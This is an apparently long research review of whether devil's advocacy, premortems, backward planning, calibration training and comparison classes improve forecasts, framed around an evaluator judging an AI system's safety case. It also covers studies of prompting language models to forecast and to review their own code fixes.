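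The experiment scored analysts on only one problem and gave them every hypothesis and all the statistics they needed. It therefore could not have shown whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. A devil's advocate might be useful for the same reason. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should work better on less clear-cut problems when it doesn't help with an easier one. That is a fair criticism of how ACH combines evidence, but it does not address whether the technique helps people find hypotheses.

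Analysts may not need a method that makes them less confident. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so making the probabilities more extreme improved the forecasts.

### AI advocates in human groups

An AI system could play devil's advocate with no social standing in the group to protect. Chiang and colleagues tried this with groups predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant read a real defendant's profile, made a prediction, and then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case, each member made a final prediction, and a majority vote decided the group's answer.

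To give RiskComp a blind spot, the researchers had removed Black defendants with few previous crimes from its training data. Its predictions were correct for 66% of defendants overall but only 48% of those in the missing group. The evaluator similarly worries that her tests left out an important kind of user.

For the devil's advocate, Chiang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an early language model much weaker than current ones. In some groups it argued against RiskComp's prediction, and in others against the majority's opinion. It either asked critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

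An advocate who challenged the majority, which is the traditional role, had no significant effect on how well groups used RiskComp's advice. When the advocate challenged RiskComp and responded to people throughout the discussion, groups became significantly better at following RiskComp when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. But the improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data, so the advocate helped least with unfamiliar kinds, where groups most needed a critic.

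The version that challenged RiskComp only with opening questions instead made people slightly less likely to reject RiskComp's correct predictions, mainly for defendants from the missing group, although the result was only marginally significant. Participants in Nemeth's compensation experiment had also defended the position that a devil's advocate attacked, which makes it less odd that arguing against advice might lead people to trust it more.

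Groups that argued with the more active critic of RiskComp made the best decisions, but their members gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. We can't tell whether their lower confidence was also more accurate, because the groups made yes-or-no predictions and nobody gave a probability that researchers could compare with how often defendants reoffended.

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could avoid the weakness of role-playing by offering "genuine opposing viewpoints". That seems doubtful, because a model told which side to take will produce objections to good advice as readily as to bad. An objection from a model told to assess the advice freely might be better evidence that something was wrong.

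Other designers use the AI to speak for a person who already disagrees. In the system described in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), a group member who disagrees with the majority can tell a language model privately, and the model rewords the objection and presents it as its own. The group would hear a sincere objection without learning who holds it, but would think it came from a devil's advocate. People in Nemeth's experiments gained least from an objection when they believed this. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied AI devil's advocates in groups where some members had more power than others. They looked at whether people felt safe, expressed their opinions and were satisfied, but not at whether their judgements were accurate.

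An AI can also help a group by having information that its members lack. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (2025), Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues gave 81 teams a hidden profile task with one correct answer. Teams with a ChatGPT-based member that had all the relevant information made more accurate decisions than teams of people alone. In other teams, the AI had only part of the information, as each human member did. Those teams mistrusted the AI, focused on criticising the information it gave them, and did no better than teams without one.

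## Do the methods improve real forecasts, and do other aids do better?

The evaluator is making a forecast, whereas most of the evidence on calibration so far comes from quizzes, where people can sometimes recall the answer. Gandhi and colleagues asked people to predict sports results, but they reported how confident people were, not how closely that confidence matched the results.

Hoch applied consider-the-opposite to future events in *Counterfactual reasoning and accuracy in predicting personal events* (1985). Business students predicted how they would fare on the job market after listing reasons for or against. A job search suits such an experiment because students care about the outcome and soon learn it. But students can also change the outcome they are predicting, for example by practising if they interview badly, and they can find out how last year's graduates fared. Considering the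 opposite could therefore help them without helping an evaluator who can't alter the system and has no similar systems to compare it with.

### Planning backwards

People often expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Asking them what might go wrong does not reliably change their predictions. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) review experiments in which thinking about obstacles led people to predict later finishing times, and others in which it had no effect. They suggest that people who want to finish soon may dismiss the obstacles they have just considered. A developer who wants approval might likewise dismiss the obstacles raised in a premortem.

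Wiese and colleagues tested a less direct method, backward planning, in which people start from the finished task, ask what the last step would be, and work back to the present. Like a premortem, this begins with an imagined ending, but the ending is a success. In all four experiments, backward planners predicted later finishing times than other people did, even though the research on explanation suggests that picturing success should make people more optimistic.

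Only the fourth experiment compared predictions with what happened. Each of 187 people recruited online chose a project with a firm deadline in the next two weeks, such as painting a canvas or writing performance reports. They planned it backwards, forwards or in whatever order they liked, then predicted how many days before the deadline they would finish. In a follow-up survey, 125 of them said that they had finished, and when. Their averages were:

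| Days before the deadline | Planned backwards | Planned forwards | No set direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted finish | 2.82 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Actual finish | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Too optimistic by | 0.18 | 1.93 | 1.21 |

Backward planners were significantly less biased than the others. Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning changed people's predictions and had no corresponding effect on when they finished. The averages don't fit that conclusion well. Compared with people who planned in any order, backward planners predicted finishing only 0.18 days later but actually finished 0.85 days earlier, so about four fifths of the difference in bias came from finishing earlier. Compared with forward planners, earlier finishing accounted for a little over a third of the difference. Among people who finished, backward planners did not differ significantly from the rest in either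 predictions or finishing times, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

If backward planning works mostly by making an optimistic prediction come true, it won't help the evaluator much, because the evaluator can't make the system safer by planning.

The averages also leave out everyone who hadn't finished or didn't reply, and some of the worst predictions were probably among them. The predictions were also a rather poor guide to who would finish first. People who predicted finishing a day earlier than others finished only about 0.3 days earlier on average. There was a weak hint that backward planners' predictions were a better guide to who would finish first, which would be the equivalent of better resolution.

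### An hour of training

Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Each year, volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The researchers had randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour and others to none.

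Training improved Brier scores in every tournament. Chang and colleagues report a gain of 6 to 11%, although their figure for the second year is 12%. They used the original Brier score, which sums the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question it is twice the score defined earlier. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38. Halving those figures gives a gain of about 0.02, close to the 0.0225 that the evaluator would expect from cutting a probability from 90% to 75% if 75% were right.

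Lower confidence probably explains little of that gain. Moore and colleagues found that, over the first three years, people forecasting alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points without training and 2.0 with it. Lowering confidence by the same amount on every forecast improves a Brier score by at most the square of the overconfidence. For 4.3 points, that is about 0.0018, less than a tenth of the gain. This comparison is rough because the two papers don't cover exactly the same forecasts.

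The training covered base rates, updating on new evidence, averaging, statistical models and common biases, and later versions added advice on political institutions and wildcards. Chang and colleagues designed it to win a tournament and say they cannot separate the effects of its parts, so it is hard to tell what trainees learned from it.

The first year came closest to a test of considering alternatives, because the researchers gave some forecasters separate "scenario training". It taught them to challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes at work, and imagine the best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, compared with 10% for those trained in probability. This is the most encouraging result so far for imagining failure as a way to improve forecasts, but the course also taught people to make their probabilities add up, to set a range that should contain the outcome 95%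 of the time, and to avoid overcorrecting for bias. Any of these lessons could have produced the gain.

Some of the benefit may also have come from paying more attention to the questions. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.90. Chang and colleagues averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open, so people who returned to it after reading the news had an advantage. In two of the four years, this extra activity accounted for a significant part of the training effect in a statistical analysis. The evaluator must give her estimate before the system's first year begins, so she can't improve it by following events.

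### Comparison classes

A comparison class is a set of similar past cases, whose outcomes give a base rate as a starting point. For example, a forecaster judging whether a government will lose an election can look up how often governments in that position have lost. In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Chang and colleagues compared the accuracy of forecasts that used different principles, scoring each forecast relative to other people's forecasts on the same question.

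Forecasts explained by comparison classes did best, with an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with at least one principle ticked. Considering other perspectives, the principle nearest to devil's advocacy, was associated with significantly worse forecasts, which averaged 0.63. Forecasts that mentioned wildcards and accidents, the principle nearest to the premortem, averaged 0.40, and this principle had no detectable relationship to accuracy.

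People chose which boxes to tick, so the results don't show that considering other perspectives made forecasts worse. Someone may look for other perspectives because her own view seems shaky. Forecasts for which people had done a post-mortem had the worst score, 1.04. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because people usually do post-mortems after getting something wrong. The result for comparison classes has the same weakness, since good forecasters may simply like using them. Chang and colleagues accept this limitation and say it would go too far to conclude that the other principles played no role.

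Moore and colleagues also studied forecasters who worked in online teams of about 15. The researchers encouraged team members to explain their reasoning and challenge forecasts they disagreed with. Among forecasters without training, those in teams were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those working alone. Teams were also less overconfident, by 2.8 points compared with 4.3, but this difference was not statistically significant. The criticism in teams was closer to genuine dissent than to devil's advocacy, because people challenged forecasts they thought were wrong. However, team members also shared information, which may have helped more than the criticism did.

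All these forecasters had some advantages over the evaluator. They saw their scores regularly, and the organisers left out events that they thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. If the true chance of serious harm is 1 in 1,000, she is working in the range that the organisers left out. Even the tournament forecasters were right only 84% of the time when they said they were certain.

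### Scenarios and sales forecasts

Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked thousands of American businesses, most of them very small, to predict their revenue for the next three months. They counted only revenue processed by one large payments company, so they could check every prediction against the company's records. Most firms could win a gift card for a prediction within 10% of the actual figure, but only 18% of predictions were that close. In one survey round, owners put their chance of winning at 63% on average.

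In two of the ten rounds, the researchers tested what they call contingent thinking. Firms described a range of possible sales, from lowest to highest, and gave each level a probability. About half the firms did this just before making their main forecast, and the rest just afterwards. If firms forecast badly because they neglect unlikely outcomes, those that considered the outcomes first should have done better.

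They didn't. The table compares this trial with three others that Bloom and colleagues ran on the same survey. A surprise is a sales figure outside the range the firm had thought possible.

| What the firms did | Predictions within 10%: untreated firms | Change | Surprises: untreated firms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered scenarios first | 19.8% | −0.6 points | 43.5% | +2.3 points |
| Looked up their recent revenue | 17.2% | **+2.0 points** | 41.0% | **−3.3 points** |
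| Could win a larger reward (per $100) | 16.1% | **+0.9 points** | 36.0% | +0.5 points |
| Practised on up to ten invented firms | 18.0% | −1.4 points | 38.7% | +1.3 points |

Bold marks the statistically significant changes.

The scenario result does not rule out a failure to consider enough outcomes as the reason for poor forecasts, although Bloom and colleagues say it appears to. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accurate predictions runs from about −3.7 to +2.5 points, so considering scenarios could have helped as much as looking up recent revenue did. Firms also only wrote down numbers, without explaining how any of them might come about. They then spent 28 seconds less on the main forecast than other firms, perhaps because they reused a figure they had just given. Bloom and colleagues added the trial late and had not preregistered it. The result is evidence against quickly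 listing possible outcomes, but only weak evidence against a premortem, in which people have to think about causes.

Firms that gave wider ranges went on to make larger errors, so they had some sense of their own uncertainty, even though their ranges were far too narrow on average. An evaluator could likewise have a fair idea of which systems she understands least but be too confident about all of them.

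Looking up recent revenue took less than a minute and worked better than any imagination exercise tested here, partly because many owners misremembered their recent revenue. Firms that did no exercise would have been 1.9 percentage points more accurate if they had repeated last quarter's figure as their prediction. But the firms that looked up their revenue did no better in the next round, when they no longer had to check their records.

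### Calibration training

Calibration training tries to improve how people judge their own uncertainty, whatever the subject. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course lasting three to four hours on 70 Canadian analysts. The course taught a version of the premortem: make an estimate, assume that it is wrong, explain why, and revise it. It also taught the equivalent bet, in which someone who says she is 80% sure chooses between winning $1,000 if she is right and spinning a wheel that pays out $1,000 80% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her estimate.

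The analysts answered questions about city populations before and after the course, so this tested knowledge rather than forecasting. For some questions, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. They were overconfident about these ranges before the course and much better calibrated afterwards. For other questions, they judged whether a statement was true or false. They were underconfident in these judgements before the course and even more underconfident afterwards.

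If the analysts had learned to monitor their own knowledge, they should have become surer on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. Analysts who improved more on one kind of question did not tend to improve more on the other, which suggests that they had not acquired a general skill. Kelly and Mandel suspect that the premortem contributed, because people doing one have to explain why they are wrong even when they are already too cautious. That is plausible, but every analyst took the whole course and there was no control group, so we can't tell from the study which part was responsible.

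Feedback alone may not help either. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments in which 610 and 871 people judged which of two cities was larger. Some learned after each answer whether they were right. Others also received a score that took their confidence into account, and a regular summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither group's calibration improved.

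The one success with future events was small. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging of their training exercises modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The researchers describe this as no more than a proof of concept. A football season also provides new results every week, and the evaluator won't have those.

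### Without a comparison class or feedback

Wiese and colleagues note that forecasters can readily find a class of comparable projects only in relatively rare cases. A rough class can still be useful if the forecast is far enough from its base rate. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2003, when about 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, 13% had some kind of weapon of mass destruction, and 17% of countries in the Middle East did. Analysts could have argued about which figure to start from, and they also had specific evidence about Iraq, but all three figures were far below the near-certainty that policymakers took from their reports. Any of the three was a reason to ask whether that evidence was strong enough to justify such confidence.

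The evaluator's two estimates are closer together. Suppose that 5% of the systems in one loosely similar group caused serious harm in their first year, and 30% in another. Her original estimate of 90% implies a 10% chance of harm and her revised estimate of 75% implies a 25% chance, so both lie between the two base rates. She could have used these rough comparisons to see that 99.9% was reckless, but not to judge whether the premortem improved on 90%.

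She has no feedback on the system's first year, but she could practise on something quicker, such as predicting the results of the next batch of tests. The evidence that such practice transfers to other forecasts is weak. In Bloom and colleagues' study, firms roughly halved their errors over ten practice forecasts, but then predicted their own sales no better than firms that hadn't practised. The equivalent bet needs no feedback, but it only checks whether her stated probability matches what she believes. If she has wrongly assumed that real users will behave like simulated ones, the bet won't correct that.

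She could still check the records before giving an estimate, rereading what each of the twelve tests involved instead of relying on her memory of the safety case. This would remind her what nobody tested, but she should expect to gain less from it than the firms did, because last quarter's sales are a good guide to next quarter's, while passes in a simulator may be a poor guide to a year of real use.

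Averaging also requires only another person's estimate, not a comparison class or feedback. But a colleague who has read the same safety case may have accepted the same assumption about users. If that assumption is wrong, the average of his 85% and her 90% would be wrong in the same direction as both estimates. She would do better to ask someone who has watched people use similar systems, and to get his estimate before showing him the developer's argument.

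## When do the methods fail for people who lack domain knowledge?

Someone who has watched people use similar systems can probably tell a plausible cause of harm from an implausible one. A newcomer doing a premortem may struggle to think of causes and conclude that harm is unlikely. He may also think of many causes but mostly implausible ones, or miss the cause that matters without noticing.

### When reasons are hard to find

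People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the ease-of-retrieval effect. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people who recalled twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. They seem to have reasoned that an assertive person wouldn't find it so hard to think of twelve. When people could blame the difficulty on distracting background music, recalling more examples made them feel more assertive.

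In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found a similar reversal when people argued against a known outcome. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won. Those asked for ten listed 6.7 on average and gave the losing side a 24% chance of winning, compared with 45% among those asked for two. Students who didn't know the result gave each side about 55%.

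A second experiment asked 79 students how likely they would have thought the actual result was if they hadn't known it. Students who didn't know it said 48%. Among those who did, the average was 58% if they had listed no alternatives, 54% if they had listed two, and 68% if they had tried to list ten. So trying to list ten alternatives made the result seem more likely in hindsight than listing none. Listing two did not have this effect, but the drop from 58% to 54% was not significant, so it is weak evidence that a short list helps.

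These students were judging past events, whereas Sanna and Schwarz asked 227 students to rate their chance of success on their own upcoming exam, using an 11-point scale. A few minutes before the exam, students who had listed nothing averaged 7.0. Those who had tried to list twelve ways they might fail averaged 8.0, almost the same as those who had listed three ways they might succeed.

The researchers couldn't check those ratings against how often students succeeded, but they could compare predictions about studying with what other students reported just before the exam. They combined how early students would finish studying and how long they would spend on it into one measure, in days. Four weeks before the exam, students who had listed nothing predicted 4.4, while the students asked just before the exam reported 0.3. Listing three ways to fail lowered the prediction to 1.1, which was much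 more realistic, but trying to list twelve left it at 4.5.

These reversals could also occur because someone who has to produce ten reasons will include some weak ones, notice that they are weak, and sensibly decide that his case is poor. One student, for example, suggested that the Gurkhas could have tried to assassinate British commanders. But in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes also rated the known outcome as more likely than people who didn't, and frowning can make a task feel harder without making anyone's reasons worse.

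In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, the events were the 2000 US presidential election and a game of college football, and people had to think of either four or twelve ways the result could have been different. Having to think of twelve increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend went the other way. This suggests that the newcomers most at risk are those who think they know the subject, because those who recognise their inexperience can use it to explain why they can't think of twelve causes of harm.

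Lawrence Sanna was the lead author of all four papers. He resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, questioned data in some of his work, and journals later retracted several of his papers. This is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with these four.

Weingarten and Hutchinson pooled more than 200 ease-of-retrieval studies in 2018 and found that ease had a medium-sized effect on judgement, although publication bias had probably inflated it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) bears more directly on domain knowledge. In one experiment, people estimated what share of failures came from causes missing from a list. Those who had thought of fewer causes beforehand gave the missing ones a larger share, apparently because thinking of more causes had been harder. In two further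 experiments, people who knew little about the subject relied on how easily causes came to mind, while those who knew more relied on the causes themselves.

In Klein's premortem, people list every reason for failure they can think of, without a target number. Asking newcomers for twenty causes is riskier, because they may think of only eight and feel reassured that they couldn't find more.

### When the reasons are poor

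Hirt and Markman tested whether an alternative has to be plausible to change someone's mind. In May and June 1993, they recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball and gave them detailed reports on the seven teams in one division. All but a control group imagined that the Montreal Expos had finished first and explained how it had happened. Some then did the same for a second team. Finally, all the participants, including the control group, estimated the probability that the Expos would finish first.

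| Whose win people explained | Mean probability given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 46% |
| The Expos' | 69% |
| The Expos', then the St. Louis Cardinals' | 45% |
| The Expos', then the Chicago Cubs' | 51% |
| The Expos', then that of another team they chose | 45% |
| The Expos', then the Florida Marlins' | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team, and new teams usually do terribly in their first season. Explaining how the Marlins might win did not significantly reduce people's confidence in the Expos, but explaining how a more credible rival might win removed the whole effect of having explained an Expos win. Even after controlling for which team's win people had explained, those who thought the second team was less likely to win gave the Expos a higher probability.

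Explaining a win by a credible rival also seems to have reminded people of other possibilities. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. People who had explained a win by the Cardinals, the Cubs or a team of their choice ranked the Phillies about second on average. Those who had explained only the Expos, or the Expos and the Marlins, ranked them about third. This is encouraging for premortems, since one good objection may lead to a better one. But the experiment covered only one division in one season, so it can't show whether people's probabilities were well calibrated.

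The effect depends on what seems plausible to the person making the estimate, so it can fail for newcomers. These baseball fans knew how new teams usually perform. Someone who had never followed the sport might have found the Marlins as convincing as the Cardinals and lowered his estimate for the Expos just as far. Similarly, a newcomer to AI systems could be swayed by an impossible cause of harm because it sounds technical. He could also think of a real danger, dismiss it as absurd, and remain as confident as before.

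Explaining a single outcome also has more effect on people who know less. Among those who explained only an Expos win, people with lower scores on a ten-question baseball quiz tended to give the Expos a higher probability. Hirt and Markman found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. So a newcomer who explains a failure will probably lower his estimate of success more than an expert would, even though he has less reason to.

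A newcomer may also lower his estimate by the same amount for every system. "Users misuse it", "an update breaks it" and "private data leaks" are possible causes of harm for almost any software. Suppose he lists these three causes for both a spelling checker and a medical adviser, and lowers his probability that each will get through a year without causing harm from 90% to 75%. If the true rates are 99% for systems like the spelling checker and 60% for systems like the medical adviser, the change worsens his expected Brier score by 0.0495 for the spelling checker and improves it by 0.0675 for the medical adviser, an average improvement of 0.009. A reviewer who knew enough to change the estimates from 90% to 99% and 60% would have improved the score by 0.049 on average, over five times as much.

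The studies described so far did not test whether newcomers cut their estimates this evenly. It is reasonable to guess that they do, because even the quiz-takers in Koriat and colleagues' experiments lost no more confidence over strong contrary reasons than over weak ones. A reviewer could check whether he does this by doing premortems for several systems and comparing the lists of failure causes. If he could swap the systems' names without anyone noticing, the lists are no reason to give the systems different probabilities.

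### When the real cause never comes to mind

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and each cause into more specific ones. Engineers use them to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree with parts missing, using a failure most drivers have experienced, a car that won't start.

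*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment in more detail. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each branch of the tree. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One shortened version omitted the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief but kept "all other problems". The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

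Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the three branches that the researchers removed from the shortened tree. Students who saw the shortened tree should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", which now included the removed causes. Their figure was only double the original 7.8%, so about four fifths of the missing 39 points went to the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

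Even that doubling may not mean that students had thought about ignition faults. If people start by dividing the failures equally among the branches they see, going from seven branches to four would raise each branch's share by three quarters, which would account for most of the increase. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three other explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure what "all other problems" covers, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They found support for forgetting and uncertainty about the label, but not for trust.

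Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Mechanics know about ignition faults, so ignorance can't explain their answers. They seem to have judged the diagram in front of them without considering what else they knew.

The evaluator is in a similar position when she reads a safety case, because the developer has already chosen which kinds of failure to discuss. If the safety case covers wrong answers, deliberate misuse and loss of service, she will probably divide most of her estimated probability of failure among those three and leave very little for anything else, such as the theft of users' records. A premortem lets her choose her own categories, but she is likely to start with the developer's if she has just read them. She would do better to list possible causes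 of failure before she opens the safety case. This takes no extra time, although none of these studies tested it.

A newcomer who has missed a cause of failure may also be too reassured by finding nothing. Unlike the discerning reviewer in the earlier example, he would probably miss a serious flaw even if there were one, so finding none should not change his estimate.

### Is expertise a cure?

Domain knowledge may help people allow for missing causes, but it doesn't seem to be enough. One experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* removed branches from a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure. People with more domain knowledge didn't allow fully for the missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people with less.

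Experts can be badly overconfident even without a misleading diagram. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Seven well-calibrated experts with independent errors would all miss only once in 128 such studies. The engineers' errors probably weren't independent, since they were all judging the same clay and may have used similar methods. For the same reason, asking seven specialists about one system may give the evaluator much less information than seven independent opinions would.

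*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), the largest test, analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results across 100 projects, 66 of which had results to compare with the forecasts. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a project's field did not make forecasters more accurate. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

This is good evidence against letting a specialist set the probability just because she is a specialist. It is weaker evidence that domain knowledge doesn't matter in a premortem. An economist who forecasts a psychology experiment may lack expertise in the field, but she still knows how experiments work and how often promising ideas disappoint. Someone who has never seen an AI system in use knows much less. The forecasters were also estimating the size of an effect, whereas someone doing a premortem has to find causes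 of failure and judge whether they are real. Domain knowledge might help much more with that than with forecasting.

None of the premortem experiments described earlier varied domain knowledge along with the premortem, so they can't show how much it matters. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* comes closest, because it compared people with more and less knowledge after they had thought of causes, but it tested how they filled in a fault tree. A direct test would give software engineers and history students the same fifty plans, half of which had failed, and collect their estimates of each plan's chance of success with and without a premortem. If premortems need domain knowledge, the premortem should widen the gap between the engineers' estimates for successful and failed plans, while the students' estimates should fall by about the same amount for both.

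### Remedies for newcomers

Asking for only a few reasons should prevent the reversal that Sanna and colleagues found. Koriat and colleagues had already improved calibration somewhat by asking for a single contradicting reason. But a newcomer who stops after two or three causes is even less likely to reach the one that matters. The evaluator could write down three causes before she states a probability, then make a longer list to decide which tests to request. If she struggles with the longer list, the reason is probably her inexperience, so she should not count the difficulty in the system's favour.

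A checklist of failure types helps people consider causes they would otherwise forget. The full fault tree served as a checklist, and students who saw it attributed 39% of failures to three branches that students with the shortened tree largely neglected. But a cause missing from the checklist may get even less attention than it would without one. Naming causes can also inflate their judged probability, as it did with the doctors' diagnoses. And a newcomer can't learn from a checklist which items apply to a particular system, because the list is the same for a spelling checker and a medical adviser.

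She can partly correct for this by using past incidents to estimate how often the cause is missing from the list. Suppose an organisation has records of 40 incidents, and 12 had causes that weren't on its checklist at the time. She should then assign about 30% of the probability of harm to unlisted causes, even if the current checklist looks complete. If her listed causes add up to a 14% chance of harm, the total should be about 20%. This method needs records from reasonably similar systems, and it doesn't correct any error in the 14% itself.

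Adding one specialist to a group of newcomers is probably the best remedy for implausible causes, because he can cross them out. He should write his own list before he sees theirs, since the mechanics added little to an incomplete diagram. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study accurately tended to forecast others accurately too, so a record of good forecasts is a better reason to choose a specialist than his confidence. If the only available specialist has no such record, the group can still ask him which causes are real and average everyone's estimates to get the probability. The average forecast in that study predicted the real effects quite well, although it was too high overall.

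A newcomer can also list what he doesn't know, without inventing a cause of failure. "I don't know whether anyone has tested it with angry users" is easier to write, and more honest, than a detailed story about an angry user. But Walters and colleagues expected the exercise to work only for people with some expertise, and asking a newcomer for twelve unknowns might backfire in the same way as asking for twelve ways to fail. Still, he can use even a short list to ask the developer for the missing tests.

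## Do the methods help language models make forecasts?

A newcomer who can't think of causes of harm could ask a language model for some. People already use these models to forecast events and review arguments, including arguments about safety. They can ask for a premortem by adding a few sentences to the prompt.

Language models also allow a cleaner experiment. People who have done a premortem can't then forecast the same event as if they hadn't, but a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without a premortem, and the second run starts with no memory of the first. The researcher can repeat this for a hundred events, wait for the outcomes and score every forecast, which none of the premortem studies with people did.

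### A premortem among 37 other prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested forecasting prompts on four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). They used 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers could not have been in the models' training data, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy before the end of 2024. A control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of 37 other prompts added something, such as a request to think step by step, the promise of a tip, or a premortem.

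With the premortem prompt, the model had to imagine and explain two futures before giving a forecast. In one, "It's one year from now and the outcome has definitely occurred", and the model had to explain what led to it. In the other, the outcome definitely hadn't occurred, and the model had to explain what prevented it.

Unlike Klein's version, this prompt treats both outcomes the same way, much as Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to do. It also never asks the model to suppose that its own forecast was wrong, because the model hasn't made one yet. The questions resolved within weeks, so the phrase "one year from now" didn't fit them very well.

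The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score (a negative number is an improvement) and how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 13.4 |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
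| Think step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | **+0.030** | 19.9 |

Only the change in bold is statistically significant. For the premortem, Schoenegger and colleagues report p = 0.774 after correcting for the number of prompts they tested, but they seem to have applied the correction twice. Their test statistic corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.14, which one correction raises to 0.40 and a second raises to 0.774. The result isn't significant at any of these values, but 0.774 makes the evidence for no effect look stronger than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the premortem's effect runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of about 0.003. An hour of training improved human forecasters' scores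 by about 0.02, and the experiment can barely rule out a benefit of that size.

A simpler analysis gave a larger improvement, 0.013, with p = 0.019 before correction and 0.089 after it. But it treated 391 comparisons as independent even though they came from four models answering the same 100 questions.

After the premortem, the models' forecasts moved two points further from 50% and their average forecast rose slightly, from 45.3% to 46.9%, so the method did not make them more cautious. Most of the human studies found the opposite. The difference may be because the prompt also asked the models for a success story. The models also had little room to become more cautious, because their forecasts were already near 50%. Their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question.

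There is also no sign that supposing an outcome added anything beyond ordinary reasoning. The control prompt asked only for a number, while the premortem had the model write out some reasoning first. "Think step by step" did the same and helped slightly more. The two prompts about similar cases also did at least as well as the premortem, and their effects remained significant in the simpler analysis after correction. This fits the human tournaments, where people who used comparison classes made the best forecasts, but the differences between these prompts are too small to rank them.

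In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem before they answer. A prompt that paired the premortem with a request to imagine different scenarios changed the score by +0.004. A longer prompt that included the premortem, base rates, pros and cons and other aids changed it by −0.009. Neither change was significant. All six models are now about two years old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

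### Telling a reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested a method closer to devil's advocacy, using newer models and work that resembles the evaluator's. Three models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each tried to fix 100 difficult software problems. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each fix and stated the probability that it worked. An ordinary reviewer simply judged whether the fix was correct, while an adversarial reviewer first had to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps. Neither could run the tests that determined whether the fix worked.

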